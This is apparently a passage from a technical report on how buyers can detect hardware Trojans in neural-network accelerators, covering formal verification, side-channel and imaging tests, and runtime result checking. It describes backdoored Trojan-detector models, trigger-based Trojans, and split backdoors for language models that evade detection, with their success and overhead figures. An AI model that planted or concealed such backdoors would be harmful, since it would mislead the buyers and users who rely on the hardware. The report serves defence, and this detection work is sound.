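A learned detector is itself a neural network or similar model, so it could contain a backdoor. Pan and Mishra, in *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, consider a user who pays an outside service to train a detector. The detector works normally on ordinary circuits but gives the wrong answer when a circuit contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. The pattern does not change what the circuit computes, so functional tests do not reveal it.

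In experiments, a normally trained detector was 98.5% accurate, and the backdoored versions performed only slightly worse overall. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases. A buyer who tested a backdoored detector on sample Trojans would see good results and have no reason to distrust it.

Pan and Mishra distinguish two ways of outsourcing the training. If the service does all the training, it sees the user's training data and can hide the model's internals. If the user downloads a general model and retrains it in-house, the attack is harder, but Pan and Mishra report that it still works. TrojanLoC also relies on downloaded language models, but it adds a separate classifier instead of retraining them. There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with those models.

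Scanning the detector for backdoors offers limited protection. Some scanners need full access to the model, which an outside service may not give. Others were designed for image classifiers and rest on assumptions that may not hold for circuits. Removing the parts of the model that ordinary circuits never activate can also fail, because an attacker can merge the backdoor with parts the model needs.

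The buyer can reduce the risk more easily by choosing the detector without the supplier's involvement and keeping the choice secret from the supplier. To exploit a backdoored detector, an attacker has to control both the detector and the circuit, alone or with an accomplice. A second detection method from a different source also helps. Hand-written rules are a good choice because an engineer can read them and they contain no trained model in which to hide a backdoor.

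## Proving that a design has no hidden behaviour

Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement about a circuit is true in every possible case, however rare. It can determine whether a register connected to a logit ever changes that logit. The buyer needs the design's source code or netlist, a suitable tool, and an engineer who can state exactly what to prove.

### How a solver covers every case

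A test runs the circuit on one input from one starting point. A formal tool instead turns the circuit into a logical formula about bits and adds a statement that a fault has occurred, such as an incorrect output. A program called a solver then looks for bit values that make both true. Any values it finds are a counterexample, which the engineer can replay in simulation. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the fault cannot occur for any input.

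When the solver finds that two values contradict each other, it discards every combination that contains both, which may be billions at once, so it doesn't have to try each combination in turn. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a solver on the multiply-and-add unit of Gemmini, an open-source neural accelerator. In about 25 milliseconds, the solver proved that a short description of the unit gives the same result as the logic extracted from its RTL for all 2^60 possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years.

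Memory makes proofs harder because a circuit may behave differently in its millionth clock cycle than in its first. Bounded model checking covers every possible input sequence from reset up to a fixed number of cycles. Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Verification of Hardware*, report that it can often handle designs with tens or even hundreds of thousands of inputs, outputs and state variables. But it misses a Trojan whose counter triggers after the last cycle checked. Classical model checking covers any number of cycles, but it can handle only a few hundred state variables.

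Interval property checking lets the solver start from any state, including one that the real circuit would take years to reach, so a proof over a few cycles holds at any time in the device's life. The solver may also start from states that the circuit can never reach, which can cause false alarms. The engineer has to rule out these states by proving additional facts about the design.

An engineer could, in principle, write a complete set of statements describing what the circuit should do and prove that the design satisfies them. According to Kunz and colleagues, this also exposes undocumented functions, including Trojans in the RTL. In industrial case studies, however, one engineer covered only about 2,000 lines of RTL per month. At that rate, a 20,000-line accelerator would take ten months of an engineer's work, which few buyers of a small design could afford.

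### Comparing the circuit with a trusted reference

Equivalence checking uses a solver to determine whether two designs can ever give different outputs for the same inputs. Chip designers routinely use it to confirm that logic synthesis has not changed a design's behaviour. Semiconductor Engineering's *Faster Formal Verification Closure for Datapaths in AI Designs* explains that this comparison of RTL and netlist usually relies on both having matching registers. Comparing RTL with C or C++ is harder because software has no clock cycles, so the tool can compare the two only at the end of an operation, such as a multiplication that takes several cycles.

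Checking the netlist against the RTL does not find a Trojan that was already in the RTL, because the netlist will contain it too. To find such a Trojan, the buyer needs a reference that does not come from the supplier.

Intel engineers have shown that this can work for large arithmetic circuits. In a paper on end-to-end formal verification, Morini, Zorn and colleagues describe how they checked AI hardware units that multiply two matrices and add a third. They wrote the C++ reference independently of the RTL, so the same mistake was unlikely to be in both. In the largest units they list, each result depends on seventeen 64-bit numbers, or 1,088 bits of input. The tools could not complete the proof unaided, so the engineers proved one entry of the result matrix and used symmetry for the rest. For example, swapping two columns of the second matrix and the same two columns of the third must also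 swap those columns of the result.

The engineers found more than 20 rare bugs this way. After the designers fixed them, the longest proof took less than 24 hours. The engineers were looking for mistakes, but a Trojan that changed a result would have failed the same comparison.

In the running example, the quantised network could serve as the reference. The main difficulty is the amount of arithmetic, because each layer builds on the previous layer's sums. *RTLREX* (2026), which recovers readable RTL from netlists, splits a comparison into smaller proofs when a direct proof is inconclusive. One of its examples adds up only 13 products, about half as many as a single activation in LeNet's first layer requires. The buyer would probably have to work layer by layer and match software values to signals in the circuit. *EquivFusion* (2026) may make this easier, because it converts PyTorch models,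 C++, Verilog and netlists into a common form and compares them in pairs.

Buyers of a programmable accelerator often have no reference to check it against. Their network gives the right answers for one task, but it does not define what each of the accelerator's instructions should do. *Formal Verification Framework for Hardware Accelerator Designs*, by Bhensdadiya, Patel and Jain, also of Intel, names the lack of precise specifications as a major obstacle. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) identifies only three machine learning accelerators with open formal descriptions, all from the same project.

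Gao and colleagues can automatically generate a description of an accelerator from its RTL. A description generated from the supplier's RTL would include any Trojan's behaviour, so it is not a trusted reference. Reading it might still reveal a function that the supplier had not mentioned. For Gemmini, the generated description included a pooling engine and several memory settings that a hand-written one had left out.

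### Comparing the circuit with itself

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues do without a reference in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*. A non-interfering accelerator gives the same result for the same input, whatever it processed before. The solver therefore receives two copies of the supplier's RTL, both with the Trojan if there is one. Both copies get the same inputs, but each can start in any state.

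A starting state represents everything that has happened to the circuit so far, so the solver can start one copy with the Trojan about to act and the other with the Trojan still dormant. If the two copies then behave differently, the solver has found a counterexample. This does not require identifying the trigger or working out how long it takes.

The two copies can't match everywhere from the beginning, because their registers start with different contents. The proof therefore follows the inputs through the circuit. Let F_k be the registers and outputs that the inputs first reach after k clock cycles. The property to prove is

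if the inputs of both copies are equal at time t, then F_k is equal in both copies at time t + k, for every k from 1 to n

where n is the number of cycles until the inputs reach nothing new. To keep the proofs small, Duque Antón and colleagues divide the property into steps of one cycle. The solver first assumes equal inputs and proves that F_1 is equal. It then assumes that F_1 is equal and proves the same for F_2, and so on. They show mathematically that some step fails exactly when the full property fails. A failed step also tells the engineer which registers differ.

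They distinguish three cases to show that no sequential Trojan can escape:

- The payload affects a register or output that the inputs can reach. The step that covers it fails.
- The payload affects only registers or outputs that the inputs never reach, as when a timer starts a circuit that drains the battery. No step covers these, so a final check lists every register and output that the proof left out, and the engineer examines them.
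- The payload affects no register and no output. It then does nothing harmful that is visible in the RTL.

This reasoning also covers Trojans that leak a secret through the chip's power use, because they too have to change some register or output.

The researchers tested the method on 28 Trojans from the Trust-Hub collection, all in encryption circuits, and detected every one. The first step detected 23, a later step detected four, and the final check detected the last one. Each step took between one and three seconds. The clean versions of the AES encryption circuits produced no false alarms. Circuits for RSA, another encryption method, produced two, and a serial port with more complex control logic produced three. The researchers could explain all five false alarms.

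### A small counter, step by step

Consider a circuit that reads a number x in every clock cycle, multiplies it by a weight of 3 and stores the product in a register p. One cycle later, it adds a bias of 1 and stores the result in the output register y:

p ← 3x

y ← p + 1

A Trojan adds a 4-bit counter c, which starts at 0 on reset and goes up by one every cycle. Whenever c is 8 or more, the Trojan flips the lowest bit of y. The Trust-Hub design AES-T2500 contains a very similar counter that flips the lowest bit of the encrypted text.

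The input reaches p after one cycle and y after two, so F_1 contains p and F_2 contains y. In the first step, both copies receive the same x and store 3x, whatever was in their registers before, so the step succeeds. In the second step, both copies have the same p, for example 15, but the solver can start one copy with c = 8 and the other with c = 0. The first copy then outputs 17 and the second 16, so the step fails with a counterexample in which the two copies differ only in c.

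Now suppose the counter has 40 bits and the Trojan activates when the highest bit is set. Both a test and a bounded check that starts at reset would have to cover 2^39 cycles, or about 550 billion, to reach the trigger. The two-copy proof takes almost no extra effort, because the solver can start the counter at any value.

If c counted images, as in FINN-Tro, instead of cycles, the new-image signal would reach it directly. The counter would then belong to F_1, and the first step would fail because the two counters started at different values. A harmless image counter would cause the same failure, so the engineer has to read each counterexample.

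Duque Antón and colleagues deal with a harmless register by assuming in the proof that it has the same value in both copies. But if an engineer mistook c for a harmless counter and made that assumption about it, the Trojan would always be active in both copies or in neither, and the proof would succeed even though the Trojan is there.

### What a neural accelerator would need

The published tests do not include a neural network, so the adaptations described here are inferences from how the proof works. The most obvious is to assume that both copies have the same weights. The engineer has to do this if the weights are in memory, because the solver could otherwise give each copy different weights, and their answers would differ for that reason alone. If the design tools built the weights into the logic, they are the same automatically.

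*Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021) handles encryption keys this way in a closely related check. It calls stored values that can influence the output "relevant state".

The assumption that memory is equal in both copies should cover only the cells that hold the genuine weights. The Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, which swaps weights as the chip loads them, keeps its replacements in a separate store. If the solver can fill that store in one copy and leave it empty in the other, the proof correctly fails. An engineer who assumed that all memory was equal would miss the Trojan. The engineer should also prove that nothing overwrites the genuine weights while the network runs.

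The proof needs another adaptation because processing one image can take a thousand cycles or more. If one copy started in the middle of an image and the other at the beginning, they would treat the same pixel differently, and the solver would report a false alarm. Both copies should therefore start at the beginning of an image, with equal values in the registers that track its progress. Pixels and sums left over from the previous image can still differ, so the proof has to show that the circuit overwrites them before using them. An attacker could try to hide a trigger among the progress registers, so the engineer should read the logic behind every register that the proof assumes to be equal.

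Some networks are supposed to remember earlier inputs. A language model, for example, usually caches values it has computed for the earlier words of a conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Its next word depends on that cache, so a plain two-copy proof would fail even on a clean accelerator.

*G-QED* (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues, 2023) extends the group's earlier consistency check to accelerators that legitimately store data from earlier inputs. The solver chooses two different input histories that leave the relevant registers with the same contents, and the accelerator must then respond identically to the same new inputs. For a language model, the cache would have to be the same after both histories. The check would still catch a Trojan that relies on a counter outside the cache, but it could miss one that reacts to a word earlier in the conversation,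 because the stored values for that word would be the same in both cases.

### Triggers that depend only on the current input

The same weakness exists in simpler networks. Suppose the Trojan in the small example has no counter and flips the lowest bit of y whenever x is 77. Both copies receive 77 and give the same wrong answer, so the proof succeeds. Duque Antón and colleagues left out three Trust-Hub accelerators because their Trojans work like this, and refer to other methods for finding such Trojans.

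The HAMLOCK circuit could escape detection for the same reason, since it reacts to a signal that the network computes from the current image. A Trojan that needs memory can also escape, for example by detecting a pattern spread across many pixels and clearing its memory at the start of every image. If the proof also starts at the beginning of an image, both copies receive the same pattern and produce the same wrong output.

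Chattopadhyay and colleagues close this gap with a separate check for what they call single-action correctness. It tests whether the circuit gives the right result for every input from at least one starting state. If earlier inputs never affect the result, an input that gives the right result once will always give it. They prove that the two checks together detect every wrong result. But checking single-action correctness requires knowing the right result, so the buyer still needs a reference.

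The two-copy proof still makes ordinary tests more useful. Without it, a correct answer shows only that the device handled that image properly at that moment. Once the engineer has proved that earlier inputs don't affect the answer, the device will keep answering that image correctly, provided that it contains the proved design and has no physical fault. The buyer could run every MNIST image once without worrying that a counter would change those answers later. Images outside the test could still contain a trigger.

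### Checking where data can flow

Another kind of proof concerns the routes data can take through a circuit. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*. They built Trojans that wait for a particular input sequence, count a set number of cycles and then stay active. Four feed wrong data into the convolution. Replacing one pixel reduced accuracy from 99.64% to 96.96%, and replacing the weights reduced it to 6.32%. A fifth leaks the weights and biases through the circuit's outputs without changing accuracy.

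Seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images did not activate the trigger. The researchers then used a commercial formal tool to check two rules. Data entering the convolution must come from the memory, and weights leaving the memory must pass through the convolution before they reach an output. For every Trojan, the tool found a route that broke a rule, taking 0.3 seconds on average. It was so fast because it only had to find the route, not the input sequence that opens it.

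These rules would not catch every Trojan. For example, a Trojan could add a constant to a logit after the convolution without breaking either rule. The researchers also knew where their own Trojans were when they chose the rules, and the paper does not report how many false alarms such rules cause in unfamiliar designs.

Several of the same researchers followed this up with six Trojans in *Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator* (2023). Most of the Trojans added less than 1.5% overhead and either succeeded more than 98% of the time or leaked data without disturbing the network's function. The researchers encoded leaked data in the output to make it harder to notice. They again discuss detection with formal methods and propose a risk assessment for deciding which parts of an accelerator to verify first.

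Information-flow tracking generalises this approach. The engineer labels some data as secret or untrusted, and the tool follows the label through every operation that uses the data. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for finding Trojans in third-party blocks. The rules for a neural accelerator have to be fairly specific. Every logit legitimately depends on the weights, so a rule that no weight may influence an output would reject a clean design. Kunz and colleagues add that commercial path-checking tools rely on the user to know which routes are suspicious and often have difficulty following data through an entire complex design.

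Proof-carrying hardware moves most of the work to the supplier, who delivers the design with a proof that a computer can check. The buyer does not have to trust the supplier, because a false proof would fail the check. But the buyer still has to decide what the supplier must prove, and confirm that the proof applies to the delivered files. Kunz and colleagues describe one framework, VeriCoq-IFT, that translates a design into the language of the proof program Coq and generates a theorem about the design's information flow. The designer still has to label the data by hand.

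### How large a design the tools can handle

The fast results for encryption circuits may not carry over to large accelerators. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran their original consistency check on a version of Nvidia's NVDLA with about 16 million logic gates, and it had not finished after 12 hours. They then divided the design into 89 parts and checked those separately. The version of the check that compares two different starting states finished for only 21 of the 46 parts suitable for consistency checks.

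A simpler version finished for all 46 and took just over a minute per bug on average. It compares inputs processed together in one batch, from a single starting state, so it could miss a Trojan that stays active or dormant for the whole batch. The experiments also used a C version of NVDLA that the researchers translated from Verilog by hand, and the bugs were ordinary mistakes. A check for Trojans would have to use the delivered RTL, because a translator might leave out the logic the buyer is looking for.

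Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues describe G-QED in their slides as thorough for designs of up to half a million gates and for about 100 clock cycles. They list designs with millions of gates, and bugs that take a trillion cycles to appear, as future work. Duque Antón and colleagues' method avoids the cycle limit because it starts from arbitrary states, but its published tests use much smaller circuits than NVDLA.

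Multiplication may be less of a problem for the two-copy proof than for a comparison with a reference. Morini and colleagues had to show that two very different ways of multiplying give the same result. Two copies of one design contain identical multipliers, so a solver can often conclude that equal inputs give equal outputs without analysing the arithmetic. This advantage is also an inference, and nobody appears to have published a two-copy proof for a complete neural accelerator.

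Control logic is likely to be harder to verify than arithmetic. When Gao and colleagues extracted and simplified descriptions of Gemmini's components, one arithmetic unit took 1.3 seconds, but the controller that directs the calculations took almost an hour and a half. They proved the basic arithmetic and data movement correct, but only tested pooling and convolution against a simulator. They also proved only one of the 256 arithmetic units correct, because all of them have the same design. A buyer looking for a Trojan would first have to confirm that the supplier had not altered any of them.

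Work on processors gives a rough idea of how much effort it takes to verify control logic. *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification and Automation*, by Chuah, Appold and Leinmüller, presents a set of properties for detecting any Trojan that modifies a single register, the program counter, which determines the next instruction. The researchers wrote a tool to generate many of these properties. The proofs took less than 24 hours, but the paper's summary is unclear about whether that was the total or the time for each proof.

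The buyer will probably need a commercial tool as well. Kunz and colleagues found in 2023 that the free ones could not produce competitive results on realistic chip designs. The proof applies only to the files the engineer loads into the tool. If the buyer proves the RTL, builds the netlist in-house and checks that the two are equivalent, the result extends to the netlist, but not to the bitstream or the board that arrives.

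## Testing the finished device

A buyer can physically test the delivered device by measuring it electrically or by opening the chip and photographing the circuit. Both kinds of test rely on comparison, so their usefulness depends on what the buyer can compare the device with.

### What the tests measure

Side-channel testing looks for a Trojan through physical effects that the designer never meant as outputs, such as power draw. A gate draws a little power each time its output switches and leaks a little when it is idle. A Trojan's gates add to the total, and its trigger logic may be switching long before the payload activates. The tester feeds the chip a fixed set of inputs, records the current it draws, and compares it with a clean chip's. A probe held over the chip can also pick up the electromagnetic field of these currents, which shows roughly where they flow.

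Signal delay is another side channel. An extra gate in a path slows the signals on it, as does an extra connection that only reads a wire. In a clock sweep, the tester raises the clock frequency in steps until the chip makes errors, which shows how long the slowest path in use takes. The detection method *LASCA* (2020) uses clock sweeps instead of power measurements because a Trojan has to be large to change the power noticeably.

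The main advantage of these tests is that the tester does not need to find the trigger. Even a Trojan that only one image in a billion would activate takes up space and draws current while dormant.

### When every chip carries the Trojan

The power a complex chip should draw is hard to calculate, so many methods need a circuit guaranteed to contain no Trojan, which Lee and colleagues call a golden circuit. Whether the buyer can get one depends on who the attacker is.

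A buyer who has thoroughly checked a custom chip's layout and worries only about the foundry can use the layout as a trusted reference. The buyer can measure a batch of chips, then open a few and compare them with the layout. If the foundry altered every chip, the opened ones will differ from the layout. If it altered only some, the opened chips that match the layout are known to be clean, and their earlier measurements can serve as the reference for the rest of the batch.

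Comparing chips with each other, or photographs of the chips with the layout, shows only whether the foundry followed the design. These checks can't detect a Trojan that the design house inserted, because the Trojan will be in the layout and in every chip.

Photographs are even less useful to the buyer in the running example. An FPGA has the same physical gates whichever bitstream the buyer loads, so photographs of its circuitry would not show the supplier's design.

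Methods described as needing no golden chip may still depend on a trusted design. *LASCA* needs no golden chip, and the earlier power method it builds on uses a trusted simulation model of the design. Trusting that model is reasonable when the foundry is the suspect. However, if the model comes from a malicious supplier's netlist, it includes the Trojan's power use and delays as part of normal behaviour.

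Self-referencing compares a chip with itself. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) explains that this removes both the need for a clean chip and the effect of differences between chips. An accelerator with many identical arithmetic units might suit this approach, because a Trojan in one unit could make that unit stand out from the others. Comparing units would not reveal a Trojan in all of them, or in a part that exists only once, such as the stage that outputs the logits.

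*Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels* (2026) describe electromagnetic methods that also need no reference. Both methods are meant to detect Trojans that are always active, whereas most published attacks on accelerators activate only when triggered.

### Photographing four real chips

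The best evidence on chip imaging comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), a study by a team at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and its partners. The team assumed that the original layout was clean and that tampering could happen during manufacturing or transport. They used four real chips, made with progressively smaller processes from 90 to 28 nanometres.

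One group, the red team, made ten changes per chip at random positions. It could not alter existing chips, so it made the changes in their layout files, as All About Circuits reports. The chips then differed from their files, as they would if a foundry had tampered with them. The blue team had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

The blue team milled and etched each chip from the back until the lowest layer was visible, then photographed that layer with an electron microscope. It contains the standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logic function. Software matched the pictures to the layout and checked for vias, the tiny vertical connections that working cells need, in areas where the layout had only filler cells, which do nothing. Everywhere else, it compared each cell with a reference picture of that cell type.

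| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms are manageable because a person can check each one by looking at a picture. Puschner and colleagues traced 161 of them to dust or debris.

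These are strong results for a buyer who distrusts the foundry, but the chips were small: the imaged area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre. At the same speed, a single microscope would take about five months to image a chip of 100 square millimetres. The method also images only the lowest layer, so it could miss a change to the wiring above.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found the three missed changes by reanalysing the same microscope images. They combined 50 examples of each cell type to get a clean pattern of its vias, then checked whether a suspect cell matched another type better than the one in the layout. This method found all 40 changes, though with many more false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

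But they found that some cells with different functions look the same. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs of cell types had identical via patterns, and most of these were opposites, such as a cell that passes a bit on and one that flips it. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one identical pair each, and the 65 nm chip had some nearly identical ones. A sharper picture of the same layer would not distinguish an identical pair, although more expensive imaging that shows the chemical treatment of the silicon might.

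To show what an attacker could do with this, Dorschel and colleagues designed a small processor and swapped two cells in its 28 nm layout. The swap gave every program full privileges. They did not manufacture the processor, but existing images of the two cell types show that this kind of imaging would miss the swap.

The designer can set the design tools not to use the look-alike cells, so that any swap becomes visible. For the 28 nm processor, this added only 0.013% to the area and 0.022% to the power. A buyer of a custom chip could require this measure in the order. It does not protect against a malicious design house, and Dorschel and colleagues expressly exclude malicious third-party blocks from their study.

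Imaging can still help a buyer who has a custom chip but no trustworthy design files. Von Rekowski (2026) reports in *Patentstreit* that researchers at the Fraunhofer institute EMFT in Munich expose chips layer by layer and reconstruct their circuits to look for patent infringement and manipulation.

### How much honest chips differ

No two chips are exactly alike, even with the same layout, because small irregularities in manufacturing, known as process variation, make some transistors faster or leakier than others. *ClusterBench* (2026) describes a study that measured about two thousand processors and memory modules and attributed their differences in power use to manufacturing.

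The best figures on variation between AI chips concern speed. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) collected more than 18,800 hours of data from large computing clusters for *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*. GPUs of the same model differed in performance by 8% on average and by up to 22%, and the slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the typical GPU. Part of this variation comes from how each chip manages its power and temperature. *PAL* (2024) reports that slow GPUs stay slow, so a tester cannot remove the difference by repeating the measurement on the same chip.

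FPGAs also vary in speed. *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (2024) reports measurements of ring oscillators on FPGAs at the XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates whose frequency shows how fast signals travel. The frequencies averaged 313 MHz and ranged from 270 to 400 MHz. This range combines differences between devices with differences between places on one device. Buying chips of the same speed grade doesn't eliminate this variation, since a grade guarantees only a minimum speed.

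The table sets these figures beside the overheads of some published Trojans. They measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.

| What differs | By how much |
|---|---|
| Power: split backdoor for language models | +0.07% |
| Power: Ahmed and colleagues' FINN-Tro | Within about 0.5%, up or down |
| Power: Amgain and colleagues' HAMLOCK, three neurons | +0.01% to +3.39% |
| Circuit size: Trojan that replaces weights during loading | +0.24% |
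| Speed: GPUs of the same model | 8% on average, up to 22% |
| Speed: ring oscillators on FPGAs | From 14% below average to 28% above |

A buyer with one suspect chip and one clean chip would have little chance of seeing most of these Trojans in a simple power reading. With many chips of each kind, the random differences average out. If the power of honest chips has a standard deviation s and the Trojan adds d, the difference between the averages of n clean and n altered chips has a standard error of s·√(2/n). For the Trojan's effect to be three times as large as this error, the buyer needs

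n = 18 · (s/d)²

chips of each kind. Suppose s is 5%, which is only an illustration. HAMLOCK's largest overhead would then take about 40 clean and 40 altered chips, and the language-model Trojan about 92,000 of each. Both groups would have to come from comparable production runs. And if the supplier is the attacker, there are no clean chips to average.

### Which claims of undetectability rest on tests

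Both teams measured the limits of imaging by counting what their methods missed in pictures of real chips. The evidence for the Trojans in neural accelerators is weaker.

Amgain and colleagues write that HAMLOCK's overhead is within normal manufacturing variation and "practically impossible to detect". They ran no hardware tests, so they inferred this from estimates. They also say that the overheads are far below the thresholds of typical inspection tools, but they don't state a threshold.

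An older rule of thumb gives less support to that claim. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) states that side-channel analysis can typically detect Trojans as small as 0.1% to 0.01% of the design, the same range as HAMLOCK's area overheads. A good laboratory with a clean chip for comparison might therefore find HAMLOCK. The language-model Trojan, with its four extra look-up tables, would be well below the limit, but its power figure is also an estimate, and nobody has published a side-channel test of it.

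Ahmed and colleagues ran FINN-Tro on a real board and concluded that its variants are "difficult to distinguish through conventional resource and power profiling", but they reported no attempt to distinguish them. Their power figures support the conclusion better than their resource figures do. Every variant's power draw was within 9 milliwatts of the clean design's, which was 1.642 watts for MNIST and 2.085 watts for CIFAR-10. But some variants used almost 7% more look-up tables or memory blocks, which a buyer with a clean build could easily see.

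Researchers are starting to test accelerators directly. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi on using machine learning and power measurements to detect Trojans in AI accelerators.

### Comparing two builds on one FPGA

Unlike a buyer of custom chips, an FPGA buyer can run the supplier's bitstream and then their own build on the same chip, so differences between chips do not affect the comparison.

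Comparison with a build from the supplier's source can expose only logic that the source lacks. To find a Trojan in the source itself, the buyer needs a separate design generated from the quantised network, with the same settings, so that both designs do the same number of multiplications at once. A buyer with a working clean build could install it instead, so this comparison is most useful for investigating a design that is already in use or that the supplier has partly written by hand.

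It is better to compare resource use first, because look-up tables and memory blocks can be counted exactly. The buyer should count them by opening the supplier's netlist in its own tools, since a dishonest supplier could edit its report. FINN-Tro's largest increase for the MNIST design is roughly 900 look-up tables. To check whether a difference of that size is normal, the buyer can build the clean design a dozen times with slightly different tool settings and see how much the counts vary. An increase of four look-up tables would probably be too small to distinguish from that variation.

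*Towards Power Characterization of FPGA Architectures To Enable Open-Source Power Estimation* (2023) reports that signals coming into a small FPGA from outside affected the power readings so much that the first results were unusable. The researchers could tell three designs apart only after switching to ring oscillators, which run without outside signals. An accelerator can't run without them because it needs images, so the buyer should send both builds the same images at the same rate.

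Temperature also affects timing. In *A 26 ps RMS time-to-digital converter core for Spartan-6 FPGAs* (2013), warming an FPGA by 15 °C slowed its ring oscillators by about 1.3%. The buyer should let the board warm up, then alternate between the two bitstreams instead of measuring one in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

Even a careful power comparison can mislead, since some of the FINN-Tro designs had lower power figures than the clean design. A large unexplained difference is a good reason to inspect the netlist, but equal power is weak evidence that the supplier added nothing.

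## Checking results while the accelerator is in use

A Trojan that escapes every acceptance test still has to change the accelerator's output to cause a misclassification. The buyer can therefore treat the accelerator as fast but untrusted, and check its results throughout its service life on a processor the supplier has never had access to. The buyer doesn't have to guess the trigger, which is the main difficulty of acceptance testing, because the attacker has to show the trigger image to the device to cause the misclassification.

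### Recomputing a random share of the results

The trusted processor can be an ordinary computer that runs the quantised network in software. It is usually too slow to repeat everything, so it recomputes a random share s of the images and compares the logits. If the accelerator can't tell which images the computer will repeat, the chance of catching any one altered result is s. If the Trojan alters k results, the chance of catching at least one is

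1 − (1 − s)^k

and on average the buyer catches the first one after 1/s altered results.

| Share recomputed | 1 altered result | 10 altered results | 100 altered results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

The choice of images to check has to be unpredictable. If the computer checked every hundredth image, a Trojan with a counter could leave the results for those images unchanged and alter the results for the other 99. It is safest to draw the random number only after the accelerator has delivered its logits.

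Recomputation works well against split backdoors such as HAMLOCK. The edited model behaves normally on the trusted processor, so almost every marked image that the buyer recomputes will show a mismatch. Recomputation also exposes weights the chip replaced during loading, whenever they change a logit. Neither recomputation nor an acceptance test exposes a backdoor that lies entirely in the model.

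Recomputing only a sample of the results can miss an attack that needs only a few wrong answers. *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Frman, Moulood and colleagues, 2026) reports a Trojan with a trigger probability of 1 in 100,000. Suppose 1 in 100,000 images triggers it and a camera takes one picture per second. If the buyer recomputes 1% of the results, catching the first altered answer would take about 116 days on average, and the device would have given about 100 wrong answers by then. If the buyer recomputes every result, it would take a little over a day.

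How much the buyer can recompute depends on the accelerator's speed. A LeNet-sized network needs 341,000 multiply-and-add operations per image, so a cheap processor can easily recompute the result for every image from a camera that takes one per second. In that case, the accelerator is useful only if the answer is needed sooner than the processor can produce it. At 700,000 images per second, the network needs about 240 billion operations per second, and a processor with a fiftieth of that capacity could recompute 2% of the results.

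The buyer doesn't have to recompute the same share of every kind of answer. If the device opens a door or passes a part as free of defects, the buyer can recompute every answer that would lead to that action before the device acts. Other answers can go through immediately, with a random share checked later. Checking later requires storing the images and logits until the processor gets to them.

### Freivalds' check

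For large layers, there is a cheaper way to check a result than to repeat the calculation. It is named after Rusins Freivalds, who published it in 1977. Suppose the accelerator has multiplied two matrices A and B and returned C. The trusted processor picks a random vector r, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each column of C, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

The brackets save work by setting the order of multiplication. The processor first multiplies B by r, which gives another vector, and then multiplies A by that vector, so it never has to multiply A by B.

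For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the accelerator returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50, and the processor has picked r = (2, 3). Then Br is (28, 38) and A(Br) is (104, 236), but Cr is (104, 239). The second entries differ, so the processor rejects the result.

The vector has to be secret. An attacker who knew that r was (2, 3) could return (46, 48) as the second row instead of (43, 50). Both numbers are wrong, but 2 · 46 + 3 · 48 is 236, so the test would pass.

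If the attacker doesn't know r, such a cancellation is a matter of luck, and the chance is easy to bound. Let D = C − AB be the error. If C is wrong, some entry D_ij is not zero. The two sides of the test differ by Dr, whose entry in row i is

D_i1 · r_1 + D_i2 · r_2 + … + D_in · r_n

If all the numbers in r except r_j are fixed, at most one value of r_j makes the sum zero, because D_ij is not zero. If the processor picks r_j at random from m values, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/m. Repeating the test k times with new random vectors reduces this chance to at most 1/m^k. A correct product always passes.

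Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices the ordinary way takes 1,024³ multiplications, or about 1.07 billion. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, with 1,024² multiplications each time, for a total of about 3.1 million, or 341 times fewer. If r contains only zeros and ones, the chance of missing an error is up to 50%. If each entry has about a million possible values, the chance is at most 1 in a million. A second test lowers it to 1 in a trillion and brings the total to 6.3 million multiplications. These limits don't depend on how small the error is or how rarely it is triggered.

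### What the check requires

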